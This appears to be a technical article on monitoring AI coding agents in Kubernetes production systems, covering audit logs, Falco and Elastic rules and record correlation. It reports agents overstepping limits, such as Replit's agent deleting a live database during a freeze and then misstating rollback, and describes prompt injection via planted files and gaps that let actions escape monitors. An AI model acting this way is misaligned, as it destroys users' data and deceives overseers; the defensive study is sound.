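# Detecting misbehaving AI coding agents in production infrastructure

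## How a coding agent comes to act in a production system

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and call outside services to finish a software task. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and Cursor are widely used examples. Developers now use these agents both to write code and to work on production, meaning the live systems that serve real users and hold real data. An agent there may read logs, look for the cause of a fault or deploy a fix. It uses working credentials, and a single wrong command can delete customer records or expose a password.

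A security team monitoring for misbehaving agents has to find the harmful action in its records, establish that an agent took it, and stop the agent before it does more damage. This is hard mainly because agents use the same commands, and often the same logins, as the engineers they assist. The overlap results from how agents choose commands and where they get their access.

### The agent loop

A coding agent runs in a cycle called the agent loop. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the version he works on at OpenAI. The program around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may request, a description of the working directory and the user's message. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to use one of the tools.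 For example, the `shell` tool in Codex takes a command, a directory to run it in and a time limit. The harness carries out the tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Anthropic's *Agent loop* gives a small example of the cycle. A developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model requests a test run, which shows three failures. It then requests the contents of two files, an edit to one of them, and a second test run. All the tests pass, and the model reports the fix in its last message. In total, the harness executes five tool calls, none of which the developer specified.

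The model acts only through the harness and has no direct connection to servers or databases. To run a shell command, the harness starts an ordinary process, so an agent's commands leave the same kinds of trace as anyone else's. The reasons for a command are in the prompt, which most security tools don't capture. The prompt also contains the output of every earlier command, including any log lines or source files the agent has read. The model produces its next request from this text, so an attacker who can write to those logs or files has a way to influence what the agent does.

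The loop continues after a tool call is refused. The model receives the rejection as the result of the call and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The model can also lose instructions during a long conversation. It can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the conversation nears that limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that this may lose detailed early instructions, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness loads separately. A developer who types "do not change anything in production" at the start of a long session may therefore have less protection than they think.

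How closely a person supervises individual calls depends on a setting. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves every file edit and shell command. In auto mode, the default in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky, without asking the user. A permission-bypass flag turns off all approval prompts, and Anthropic advises developers to use it only in containers and other isolated environments. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that users who face constant approval requests get into the habit of approving them without reading them. Mistakes in production are also harder to reverse than mistakes in code. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit, but it saves no copy of a remote database or a deployment.

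### Where the credentials come from

The simplest way for an agent to gain access is to inherit it from its user. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." What this access allows in production depends on the system. The examples here use Kubernetes, the software with which many companies run applications across a group of machines.

A Kubernetes installation is called a cluster. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* describes it as a set of worker machines, called nodes, and a control plane that manages them. Applications run in containers, which are packaged programs isolated from others on the same machine. A pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs, holds one or more containers that share a network address. Requests to read or change anything in the cluster normally pass through the API server, which is part of the control plane. Engineers usually send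 these requests with a command-line program named `kubectl`.

`kubectl` reads which cluster to contact and which login to use from a configuration file, by default one in the user's home directory. Kubernetes' *Organizing Cluster Access Using kubeconfig Files* explains that the file groups a cluster, a user and a namespace (a named division of the cluster) into a "context", and that `kubectl` uses the current context unless the command specifies another. An agent on a developer's laptop runs as that developer and reads the same file. If the developer last worked on the production cluster, the agent's next `kubectl` command goes to production under the developer's name. Nobody has to grant the agent access separately, and the shared name later makes it difficult to distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's.

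A team can instead give the agent its own identity. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* distinguishes user accounts, intended for people, from service accounts, intended for software. Software authenticates as a service account by presenting a token. Kubernetes can issue short-lived tokens, which the project recommends because anyone who obtains a long-lived token can keep misusing it.

Agents also find credentials that nobody meant them to use. NVIDIA points out that developers' working folders often contain files of API tokens, and an agent searching a folder for the cause of an error may read those files too. In the blog post *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) reports that an agent at the startup PocketOS reached the production database with a credential it had found in the code.

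Role-based permissions determine what the API server lets an agent do, whichever login the agent uses. An administrator writes a role that lists permitted operations, then binds it to a user, group or service account. Permission to run commands inside a container is a separate entry, `pods/exec`, which the administrator can limit to pods with particular names. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* notes that permissions are purely additive and that there are no deny rules. An administrator therefore cannot write a role that lets a developer run commands in a pod but forbids the developer's agent from doing so if both use the same login.

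### One command in a payment pod

Suppose that a developer gives an agent this task: "The payment service is returning errors. Find out why." The agent lists the pods, reads the log of one named `payments-api`, and finds a series of failed connections to the database. A wrong address or a wrong password would explain them. The model's next request is for this command:

`kubectl exec payments-api -- sh -c env`

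`kubectl exec` runs a program inside a container that is already running. Here the program is a shell, which prints the container's environment variables, the named settings that a program receives when it starts. One of them is the database password. Applications are commonly configured this way. Kubernetes keeps passwords in objects called Secrets, and a container can receive them as files or, as Kubernetes' *Secrets* explains, as environment variables.

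The command is ordinary. Kubernetes' *Get a Shell to a Running Container*, a tutorial for beginners, teaches readers to use `kubectl exec` to open a shell and then to list a container's environment variables. An engineer investigating the same fault might well run the same command. When an agent runs it, though, the harness adds the output to the prompt, so the password goes to whichever company hosts the model. Claude Code also writes the result of every tool call to an unencrypted session file on the developer's computer.

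The command alone does not show whether anything has gone wrong. If the developer is responsible for the payment service, expected the agent to look inside the pod, and would have approved the command if asked, then the command is authorised debugging and there is no reason to stop it.

The same command would be overreach if the developer had told the agent to look only at the logs, or if the company barred agents from production pods. Overreach is when an agent, with no attacker involved, tries to finish a task by doing something its user did not authorise. Kubernetes checks only whether the developer's login may run commands in the pod, so its permissions can't show whether a command was overreach. The limit on the agent may exist only in an instruction the developer typed, in a company policy, or in an expectation that nobody wrote down.

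The best-known case involved Replit, a company whose platform builds software from plain-language descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's agent and had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. Fortune reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite the freeze and explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent then told Lemkin that the platform's rollback function could not restore the data. He recovered it manually.

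Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's own social media posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent's explanation is less reliable. It attributed the deletion to "panicking" over empty query results, but it had just given a wrong answer about rollback and could as easily be wrong about why it deleted the data. The agent could clearly still write to the live database during the freeze. To address this, Replit introduced automatic separation of development and production databases, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

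An agent can also overreach while apparently trying to follow its instructions. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told Claude Code to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. While clearing out an old test folder, the agent followed links that pointed back to the originals and deleted 48,218 of them in under two minutes. The story is based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and the files were on the developer's own computer, not in a production system. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Cyera, which sells products for monitoring AI systems, counts 188 cases of damage by agents with no attacker involved. The count does not show how often agents overreach in ordinary use.

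Hijacking occurs when an agent follows instructions that an attacker planted in material it reads. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and NVIDIA considers it the primary threat to coding agents. One documented route is through instruction files. Claude Code loads a file named `CLAUDE.md` from the project folder, and Cursor has a similar file. If an attacker publishes a code repository with a doctored version of the file, the attacker's text enters the prompt of any agent that a developer starts there. NVIDIA also lists pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), a project's change history, and replies from outside services connected to the agent. In the payment example, the planted text might tell the agent to print the environment variables and send them to an outside address. The `kubectl` command would look the same as before, and only the next step would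 differ.

In an intrusion, the attacker acts in the system directly, with stolen credentials or with an agent of their own. NVIDIA describes how this can start on a developer's machine, where the attacker obtains a remote shell, explores, and copies the keys that open other systems. An attacker who copied the `kubectl` configuration file could run the payment command from another computer, and the API server would accept the login as the developer's. Hijacking can also turn into intrusion if planted text induces an agent to open a remote shell, because the attacker can then act through the shell without the agent.

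### From record to response

A security team handles a command like this one in five steps. First, some system must *record* the action. The API server can log the request to enter the pod, and software on the developer's laptop can log that a process started `kubectl`. The team must then *attribute* the action to the developer, the agent or an outsider. Next, it must *judge* whether the action was acceptable, which requires knowing the task and the rules in force. If the action looks wrong, the system must *alert* someone, and that person or an automatic control must *respond*, for instance by stopping the agent, withdrawing its credential or changing the database password. In practice, a rule provides a rough judgement before the alert, and a person makes a better one afterwards. A failure at any step weakens the ones that follow. For example, a team that mistakes an intrusion for an agent's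 error may stop the agent but leave the attacker with a working login.

Most larger companies already have a security operations centre (SOC), the team that receives and investigates alerts. Much of its information comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records behaviour on a computer and alerts on suspicious actions or blocks them. Companies acquired both to catch human attackers and malicious programs. An EDR product on the developer's laptop can record the agent starting `kubectl`, but the shell that prints the password runs on a node in the cluster, where only a separate monitor would detect it.

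A true positive is an alert on conduct the team wanted to catch, and a false positive is an alert on harmless conduct. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. A rule that flagged every shell in a production pod would catch all four versions of the payment command, but it would also flag every engineer who followed the Kubernetes tutorial on a live system.

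## What the Kubernetes audit log records when an agent enters a pod

An investigation of the payment command would normally start with the API server's audit log. Kubernetes' *Auditing* describes this log as a chronological record of requests from users, applications and the control plane. The log can show which login entered which pod and when, but not what the command printed or whether a person or an agent chose to run it. Some clusters have no such log, because the API server records nothing until an administrator gives it an audit policy.

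### From the laptop to the container

The agent's harness runs `kubectl` on the developer's laptop. `kubectl` sends the API server a request with the credentials from the developer's configuration file. The API server authenticates the request by identifying the user those credentials belong to, then checks whether that user's roles include permission on `pods/exec`, the pod's `exec` subresource.

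Most requests to the API server end after one reply, but an exec request needs a connection that stays open and carries data both ways. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-4006*, the design document for the current method, `kubectl` opens this connection by sending an HTTP GET request that asks to switch to WebSockets, a standard protocol for two-way streaming. If the API server accepts, it returns status code 101, "Switching Protocols". Older versions of `kubectl` sent a POST request and used the SPDY protocol. WebSockets became the default for exec in version 1.30.

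The switch from POST to GET affected permissions because Kubernetes treats a POST request for exec as the verb `create` and a GET request as the verb `get`. Roles that granted only `get`, such as a typical read-only "viewer" role, therefore unintentionally began to allow `kubectl exec`. Version 1.35 fixed this by adding a check for `create`. A team that gave an agent a read-only role on an earlier version may have unknowingly let it run commands in pods.

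Once the request passes these checks, the API server connects to the kubelet, the program that manages the containers on each node. Kubernetes' *Communication between Nodes and the Control Plane* lists attaching to running pods among the uses of this connection. The kubelet then requests an exec session from the container runtime, the software that runs the containers. According to Kubernetes' *Container Runtime Interface streaming explained* (2024), the runtime validates the request and returns an address for the session. When the client connects to that address, the runtime starts the new process inside the container and streams its output back. The first byte of each packet identifies the stream as input (0), output (1) or error messages (2).

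In the payment example, the new process is the shell that runs `env`. Its output travels back through the kubelet and the API server to `kubectl` on the laptop. On the node, the chain of parent processes leads from the shell to the container runtime, not to `kubectl` or the harness, which run on another machine. An investigator needs the audit event to connect the shell to the laptop, because it contains the developer's login and source address as well as the pod and the command.

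### Reading the audit event

An event for the payment command might look like this, with invented values and some fields omitted:

```json
{
  "level": "Request",
  "auditID": "7b2c41de-90aa-4c55-8f0e-3d1b6a92e7f4",
  "stage": "ResponseStarted",
  "requestURI": "/api/v1/namespaces/payments/pods/payments-api/exec?command=sh&command=-c&command=env&container=api&stderr=true&stdout=true",
  "verb": "get",
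  "user": {
    "username": "dana@example.com",
    "groups": ["payments-developers", "system:authenticated"]
  },
  "sourceIPs": ["203.0.113.24"],
  "userAgent": "kubectl/v1.37.0 (darwin/arm64)",
  "objectRef": {
    "resource": "pods",
    "subresource": "exec",
    "namespace": "payments",
    "name": "payments-api"
  },
  "responseStatus": {"code": 101},
  "requestReceivedTimestamp": "2026-10-06T14:03:11.204518Z",
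  "stageTimestamp": "2026-10-06T14:03:11.231907Z",
  "annotations": {"authorization.k8s.io/decision": "allow"}
}
```

Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* defines the audit log's fields. The `user` field holds the authenticated login and its groups, which here are the developer's. Some events also include a fingerprint of the certificate used to log in, but an intruder who copied the developer's configuration file would produce the same fingerprint.

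A separate field, `impersonatedUser`, appears when a client logs in under one identity and asks to act as another. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) proposes that agents use impersonation so that the log records both the agent and the person it works for. The developer's agent in the example has no identity of its own, so the event has only one name.

`sourceIPs` lists the address the request came from and any proxies it passed through. The client can forge every address except the last, which is the one that connected to the API server and may belong to a company gateway rather than the developer's laptop. The developer and the agent share a machine, so this field can't distinguish them. It is more useful for detecting an intruder, who may connect from an unfamiliar address.

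The client program sets `userAgent` itself, and Kubernetes warns that readers must not trust it. Elastic's *Kubernetes Pod Exec Potential Reverse Shell*, an alert rule from a security monitoring software vendor, advises analysts to check the user agent for "human kubectl vs automation". Even an accurate user agent can't distinguish a coding agent from a person when both run the same `kubectl`.

`verb` and `objectRef` describe the operation and its target. An analyst needs both fields because a `get` on a pod is a harmless read, while a `get` on the pod's `exec` subresource runs a program inside it. `requestURI` is the address that `kubectl` requested, including the request's options. It holds each part of the command in a separate `command=` entry, in this case `sh`, `-c` and `env`.

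The code in `responseStatus` shows that the connection switched to streaming, not whether the command succeeded. The command's exit code is sent inside the stream, which the audit log does not capture. If the API server had refused the request, the event would contain an error code such as 403. An agent that keeps trying after a refusal can leave a series of failed requests in the log before one that works.

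Each event has two timestamps, one for when the request arrived and one for the stage the event describes. An investigator can find how long a session lasted by subtracting the arrival time from the stage time in its closing event. All events from one request have the same `auditID`. The annotation `allow` records that the developer's roles permitted the request, which doesn't show that the developer approved it.

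### What to record, and what it costs

A single request can produce several events, one for each stage of handling. The API server generates `RequestReceived` when the request arrives, `ResponseStarted` when the reply begins, `ResponseComplete` when the reply ends, and `Panic` if there is an internal failure. Only long-running requests produce a `ResponseStarted` event. An exec session counts as long-running, so the log can contain one event when a shell opens and another when it closes.

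The audit policy is an ordered list of rules. The first rule that matches a request sets the audit level, which determines how much of the request the API server logs.

| Level | Contents of the event | Effect for the payment command |
|---|---|---|
| None | No event | No trace in this log |
| Metadata | User, time, resource, verb and other details, without request or response bodies | The full command, because it is part of the request URI |
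| Request | Metadata and the request body | Little or nothing more |
| RequestResponse | Metadata and both bodies | Still no output from the command |

Whether an exec leaves any record can depend on the order and wording of the audit policy's rules. Kubernetes's sample policy has a rule that logs changes to `pods` at the RequestResponse level, but it does not match subresources such as `pods/exec`. A later rule, which covers the remaining core resources, logs exec requests at the Request level. An administrator who wrote only the rule for `pods` would have no record of anyone entering a pod, because the default level is None.

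Higher audit levels put more secrets in the log. KubeDojo's *Module 6.1*, part of a community course, warns that logging Secrets at the RequestResponse level can copy the secret data into the audit store. The sample policy logs these requests at the Metadata level. GoLinuxCloud's *Kubernetes Audit Logging with Policy Examples* points out that when someone creates a pod, the request body recorded at the Request level can contain passwords written directly into the pod's definition.

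Even at the Metadata level, the audit log can expose secrets passed in an exec command. Suppose the agent reads the database password and tests it by running a database client in the pod with the password as an argument. The password is then part of the request URI, which the API server logs at every level except None, so anyone who can search the audit log can read the password.

Logging also uses memory and storage. The API server keeps extra context for each request it audits, and each recorded stage adds an event. In an example from Kubernetes, a server that receives 100 requests a second and records two stages of each produces about 200 events a second. The sample policy reduces this volume by omitting the `RequestReceived` stage.

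The API server can write audit events to a local file or send them to an outside service. When it sends them, it buffers up to 10,000 by default and drops events if they arrive fast enough to overflow the buffer. A missing event is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. Administrators can choose a stricter mode in which a request fails if the server can't log its arrival. This protects the record, but a fault in the logging system could lock engineers out of the cluster during an outage.

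### A single command and an open shell

`kubectl` sends the whole payment command in the request, the container runs it, and the session ends. The log therefore contains everything the agent asked the container to run, but not the result.

An engineer debugging by hand is more likely to open an interactive shell with `kubectl exec -it payments-api -- sh` and type commands into it. The request URI then contains `command=sh`, `stdin=true` and `tty=true`, which show that the session accepted terminal input. If the engineer types `env`, the keystrokes travel through the open connection as stream data. According to GoLinuxCloud, the audit log records the exec request and its initial options, but not the terminal stream or the commands typed later.

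Agents often leave a more detailed record than people do. If an agent inspects a container with ten separate `kubectl exec` commands, the log records ten requests, each with its own arguments. But an agent that can keep a terminal open between tool calls can also use an interactive shell, and the log then omits the commands run inside that shell, as it does for a person.

A team that wants the contents of a session needs a separate recorder on the connection to the pod. Tailscale, a networking company, offered a proxy in front of the API server that could record `kubectl exec` sessions, including their output. The company has since deprecated the feature and directs customers to another of its products. A recording of the payment session would contain the database password, so the team would have to protect the recordings as carefully as the password.

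### Activity that never reaches the log

The audit log records only requests to the API server. Once the shell is running, the log does not record the programs it starts, the files it opens or the network connections it makes, because the node's operating system handles those. If planted text led the agent to send the environment variables to an outside address from inside the container, the audit log might show the command that started the transfer, but not the transfer itself. Detecting the transfer requires a monitor on the node that observes system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system.

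Commands can also run in a container without an exec request to the API server. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that users with rights to the kubelet's interface can run commands in every pod on the node, and that this access bypasses audit logging. Administrators need to keep that permission rare, and a coding agent debugging a payment service doesn't need it.

The audit log also doesn't record the work on the laptop, including the developer's instructions, the log lines the agent read before it chose the command, and any approval prompt. An investigator has to look for those in the agent's own records to tell authorised debugging from overreach.

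### Elastic's rule for exec

Elastic publishes the rules that its product uses to search logs for suspicious events. Elastic's *Kubernetes User Exec into Pod* (2022), last updated in September 2026, raises an alert when an audit event meets all of these conditions:

- The subresource is `exec`, and the verb is `get` or `create`.
- The stage is `ResponseStarted` or `ResponseComplete`.
- The audit level is `Request`.
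- The authorisation decision is `allow`.
- None of the rule's exclusions applies.

The verb condition covers both the current and the older form of `kubectl exec`. A rule that matched only `create` would miss every exec over WebSockets. The stage condition affects how soon an alert can arrive. Version 208 of Elastic's *Kubernetes User Exec into Pod* matched only the `ResponseComplete` stage, so an interactive shell could stay open for an hour before the rule matched anything. The current version can match as the session opens.

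The level condition could make the rule miss exec events. Kubernetes also publishes a minimal policy that logs every request at the Metadata level. On a cluster with that policy, the rule as written would never match an exec event, even though the event would contain the developer's name, the pod and the whole command. A team that adopts the rule should run a harmless exec in a test pod and check that an alert appears.

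The rule requires `allow`, so it also ignores refused attempts, which can be informative. Narasimha recommends leaving `pods/exec` out of agents' roles. On a cluster that follows this advice, an agent that tries to enter a pod under its own identity produces only refusals.

The exclusions cover known automation in five namespaces: a storage controller, a vulnerability scanner, software that runs GitLab build jobs, disk-space checks on an Elasticsearch cluster, and status checks in `kube-system`, the namespace for objects that Kubernetes itself creates. Most require a particular command as well as a particular namespace, but the one for the storage controller applies to any command in pods with a matching name. One exclusion in `kube-system` covers an interactive shell opened with a specific command line. Whoever deploys the rule should check whether these exclusions suit their cluster.

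None of the exclusions covers the `payments` namespace, so the payment command would trigger a medium-severity alert if the cluster logs exec at the right level. The alert would identify the developer's login, the pod and the command. An engineer who ran the same command by hand would trigger an identical alert, and Elastic labels the rule "Noise: High".

Under the accompanying guide, the analyst identifies the user, confirms that the user had legitimate access, considers what data the pod can reach, looks for related alerts from the same user or address, and reviews the user's history. For the payment command, these checks lead to a developer with valid access, working from a familiar address on a service they maintain. The findings would be the same if the developer had told the agent to look only at the logs, or if an attacker had planted instructions in a log line. The guide has no step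 for identifying which program started `kubectl`, and the audit log does not record it.

To reduce false positives, the guide suggests exempting user accounts that regularly use exec for legitimate work. Engineers who debug production are the obvious candidates, but they may also run coding agents there. Exempting an engineer's account also silences the alert for any agent that uses it.

The password would already be in the prompt by the time an analyst opened the alert, so the alert could not prevent that exposure. Version 208 ran every five minutes, and an agent can make many more tool calls in that time.

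A more selective Elastic rule, *Kubernetes Pod Exec Sensitive File or Credential Path Access*, decodes the request URI and looks for commands that read sensitive files. Its risk score is 73, compared with 47 for the general exec rule, so a team can treat a command that opens a credential file as more urgent than one that checks disk space. The rule works only when the command is in the URI, so it can't detect the same file access from inside an interactive shell.

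### Google's finding for kube-system

Google Cloud's monitoring service, Security Command Center, reduces the noise by watching one namespace. It reports a finding when someone uses `exec` or `attach` on a container in `kube-system`. `attach`, which Elastic's exec rule does not cover, connects to a process already running in the container. Google's description of the finding lists no exclusions for particular users or commands. Google acknowledges that people sometimes use both operations for legitimate debugging, but recommends a review because unexpected commands in this namespace are unusual.

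The payment command would produce no finding, because its pod is in the `payments` namespace. A company that relied on this detector alone would not learn that an agent had printed a production password. The detector protects the cluster's own components, and applications that hold customer data usually run elsewhere.

The example would trigger it if the agent suspected that a fault in the cluster's name lookup service was causing the failed database connections and ran a command in one of that service's pods, which commonly run in `kube-system`. Security Command Center would then report a finding under the developer's account.

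Google Cloud then asks the analyst to use the audit logs to decide whether the activity was expected of that account, to look for other signs of malicious activity by it, and to review the roles that allowed the access. If the developer had never touched the name lookup service, the activity would look unexpected, which would be a good reason to investigate. But it would look equally unexpected whether an agent had gone beyond its task or an intruder had used the developer's login.

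### When the agent calls the cloud provider

Many agents can also use a cloud provider's command-line program, which sends requests to the provider instead of the cluster. If the agent in the payment example restarted or deleted the database this way, the event would be in the provider's own log and not in the Kubernetes audit log. Narasimha lists the main provider logs as AWS CloudTrail, Azure Monitor and Entra sign-in logs, and Google's Cloud Audit Logs.

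The two kinds of log overlap where the provider runs the cluster. In Google's log, an exec appears as an action named `io.k8s.core.v1.pods.exec.get` or `io.k8s.core.v1.pods.exec.create`, with the user's email address. detection.fyi's *GKE User Exec into Pod* reproduces a rule for these actions that ignores accounts whose names begin with `system:`. The rule alerts on values absent from recent history and is labeled "Noise: Low", but an agent whose activity matches what the log already contains may not trigger it.

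A cloud log, like the Kubernetes log, attributes an action to a credential. Narasimha recommends replacing fixed keys with short-lived cloud credentials tied to each agent's identity, so that the provider's log can attribute a call to the agent that made it. The paper reports no measurements of how well this works. If an agent instead uses a fixed key from a project file, the cloud log will show the account that owns the key, while the cluster log shows the developer. An investigator would then need the records on the laptop to connect both names to the same agent's work.

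## Watching the agent's processes and tool calls

The audit log records which login entered the payment pod, but not what happened on the developer's laptop beforehand or inside the container afterwards. A security team needs records from those two machines to find out. It can collect them from the operating system, which handles every program an agent starts, or from the agent's harness, which handles every tool call. An agent has little influence over the operating system's records. The harness's records are easier to switch off, but they can include the developer's request and the approval decision.

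### From a system call to an alert

On Linux, monitors can use eBPF to observe system calls, such as those that open a file or start a program. eBPF runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Before loading each program, the kernel checks that it will finish and access memory safely. These checks matter on production machines, where a kernel fault could bring down everything running on the machine.

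Suppose that the node with the payment pod has such a monitor. When the agent's command arrives, four things happen:

1. The container runtime starts `sh` with `execve`, the system call that loads and runs a program. This triggers a probe, which is an eBPF program that the monitor has attached to that call.
2. The probe copies the program's path, arguments, user and parent process, and passes them to the main part of the monitor, which runs outside the kernel.
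3. The monitor adds the names of the container, pod and namespace. It also looks up the process ancestry, the chain showing which program started which.
4. The monitor tests the completed event against its rules and raises an alert if one matches.

The shell then runs `env`, which triggers a second `execve` event that goes through the same steps. File opens and network connections also produce events, with a file path or a remote address instead of the program's arguments.

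Falco, an open-source monitor for Linux machines and Kubernetes clusters, works this way. A Falco rule for the payment command could look like this:

```yaml
- rule: Environment listed in a payment pod
  desc: Someone ran env in the payments namespace
  condition: >
    spawned_process and container
    and k8s.ns.name = "payments"
    and proc.name = "env"
  output: >
    env ran (pod=%k8s.pod.name user=%user.name command=%proc.cmdline)
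  priority: WARNING
```

`spawned_process` and `container` are shorthand for longer conditions. In iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, part of a Kubernetes course, `spawned_process` stands for a completed `execve` call, and `container` stands for a process that runs in a container rather than directly on the host.

This rule would catch the payment command, but an agent has other ways to get the same password. For example, the shell's built-in command `set` also lists the variables, but it doesn't start a new process for the rule to match. A rule that detects when a program opens a password file wouldn't help either, because the container runtime gives the variables to the shell when it starts, and `env` then reads the password from its own memory. The event doesn't include the program's output, so an analyst can infer that the password was exposed but can't confirm it.

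Falco's own rule for shells in containers would also miss the command, because it matches only when the shell has a terminal attached. *Falco Ruleを紹介するシリーズ* (2022), a Japanese series that explains the rules one at a time, reproduces a version with this condition, and the iximiuz course includes it in a simplified version. An engineer who starts a debugging session with `kubectl exec -it` gets a terminal and would trigger an alert, but the agent ran its one-line command without one.

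The team also needs to check which rules it has installed. Falco listed 90 rules in July 2025, of which 25 came with the standard package. Administrators have to install the others themselves and may have to adapt them.

Falco reports an event and leaves the process running. Tetragon, an open-source monitor from the Cilium networking project, can also intervene. A Tetragon policy names a point in the kernel, the conditions to test there and an action. The action can report the event, kill the process, or make the kernel return an error instead of carrying out the call. The test runs inside the kernel, so a policy could kill `env` before it printed the password. Killing a process doesn't always prevent the call already in progress. A process killed while writing to a file may still have written its data, so a policy that must prevent the write should also return an error. A mistaken rule does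 more harm in Tetragon than in Falco, because it can kill a command run by an engineer repairing an outage.

### Sixty-four program starts behind one answer

Agents start far more programs than their users see. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, recorded the system calls of Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They work for Sysdig, which sells monitoring products built on Falco. In one session, the agent ran through its loop five times in 10 seconds. Each time, it started a new `bash` shell that ran one command and exited, then contacted the model again. The kernel handled 64 `execve` calls, about 13 per iteration, and the agent made several encrypted outbound connections, but the developer saw only one response.

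A single tool call can start many programs, because a command that runs tests or builds software starts other programs. Hernández and Lo Prete do not say what the session's task was or give a figure for typical sessions, so their numbers only illustrate the scale, but they are high enough to make reviewing program starts one at a time impractical.

Security teams usually cope with such volumes by learning what is normal for each program. A database server, for example, opens its data files and accepts connections, and its code limits what else it can do. If it starts a shell, something is probably wrong. Hernández and Lo Prete argue that this method works poorly for coding agents. An agent's code lets it read any file, start any program and contact any address that its user can. What it does in a session depends on the prompt, which changes with every request. They conclude that an agent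 is more like a person at a keyboard than a conventional program.

The argument concerns what a team can predict from the program file. A team that also knows the task can predict more. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) found this in *AgentSpy* by comparing repeated runs of Codex. They ran each of 77 tasks three times with each of three models, and reduced every run to the commands it started, the files it read or wrote, and the hosts it contacted.

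To compare two runs, they calculated each item's share of the total for its type. For commands, the similarity is the sum of the smaller shares divided by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose one run starts `kubectl` three times and `grep` once, and another starts each of them twice. The shares are 3/4 and 1/4 in the first run, and 1/2 each in the second. The similarity is (1/2 + 1/4) / (3/4 + 1/2), or 0.6. Identical shares give 1, and runs with nothing in common give 0. The overall score is the average of the similarities for commands, files and hosts.

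With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.30 for groups that mixed in runs of another task. Across all three models, the same-task group scored higher in 92.2% of comparisons. The test was fairly easy because the researchers chose the other task for having the most different instructions. The results still suggest that a company running an agent on one fixed job could learn roughly what the job involves.

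A similarity of 0.60 leaves a lot of ordinary variation. In one task, checking a bibliography for invented references, two runs never used the download program `curl` and the third started it 32 times. All three passed the task's tests. An alert on unfamiliar programs would have flagged the third run, although it was not an attack. The problem is worse on a developer's laptop, because the task changes many times a day and the monitor has no record of what the task is.

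Sysdig's rules therefore flag specific actions that its researchers consider suspicious in any task. They detect when an agent is installed, reads sensitive files, or starts with its safety controls turned off, and when an unrelated program reads an agent's stored credentials. Most of these rules work only if the monitor can recognise the agent's process. Codex has its own executable, but Gemini CLI runs inside the general-purpose Node interpreter, so a rule must also check where the program is installed and what started it.

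### Joining the laptop, the audit log and the pod

Once a monitor has recognised an agent on the laptop, it can trace the payment command's parent processes. The agent started a shell, which started `kubectl`. The chain ends at `kubectl` because the shell in the pod descends from the container runtime on the node.

Every exec looks like this on the node, whoever requested it. Elastic's alert rule *Interactive Shell Launched via Unusual Parent Process in a Container* excludes shells whose parent is `runc`, a program that container runtimes use to start processes. The title implies that the rule excludes them because `runc` is a usual parent for a shell in a container. The user name doesn't identify the requester either, because it belongs to an account inside the container, often `root`, and not to the developer.

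The audit event links the two machines through the developer's login, the pod and the command. The table shows the audit event from the earlier example next to invented records from the other two places. The developer uses a Mac, where Falco's system-call monitoring doesn't run, so the laptop record comes from an EDR product.

| Time (UTC) | Source | User | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03:10.910 | EDR on the laptop `dana-mac` | `dana` | `claude` started `zsh`, which started `kubectl exec payments-api -- sh -c env` |
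| 14:03:11.204 | API server audit log | `dana@example.com`, from 203.0.113.24 | Exec request for `sh`, `-c`, `env` in `payments-api`, namespace `payments` |
| 14:03:11.318 | Falco on the node | `root` | `runc` started `sh -c env` in `payments-api`, namespace `payments` |

An investigator who starts from the Falco alert knows the pod, command and time, but not the person. They search the audit log for exec requests to `payments-api` in the preceding seconds and find one with the same command, made under the login `dana@example.com`. They then look up which laptop and local account belong to that login, and search the EDR records for `kubectl` processes that started shortly before the request. They find one that descends from a `claude` process.

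The three records share no common identifier. The `auditID` exists only in the API server's log, and a process number identifies a process only on its own machine. The investigator has to match the records by time, user, pod and command, and the match is convincing only if no other record fits equally well. If the developer ran the same command by hand in another window within a second of the agent, the audit log would contain two requests with the same login, address, pod and command. The laptop's records would show two `kubectl` processes with different parents, but the investigator might be unable to tell which process sent which request.

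Clock errors also make it harder to match a process to a request. If the laptop's clock runs two seconds fast, `kubectl` appears to start after the API server received its request. The investigator can allow for this by searching a longer period, but that makes a second match more likely. Companies can reduce the problem by synchronising clocks and recording each laptop's offset.

For an interactive shell, the investigator has to make only one match, using the audit event to connect the opening of the shell to the laptop. Commands typed later descend from that shell on the node, so process ancestry links them to the same session. Falco can therefore supply the commands missing from the audit log while the shell is open, except built-in ones such as `set`.

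### Connecting a command to the model's reply

The joined records show that the agent ran the command, but not why. The reason is in the traffic between the harness and the model, which is encrypted. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reads this traffic without changing the agent. Programs that use the OpenSSL encryption library pass it plain text through `SSL_write` and receive decrypted text through `SSL_read`. AgentSight attaches eBPF probes to both functions and copies the text before encryption or after decryption.

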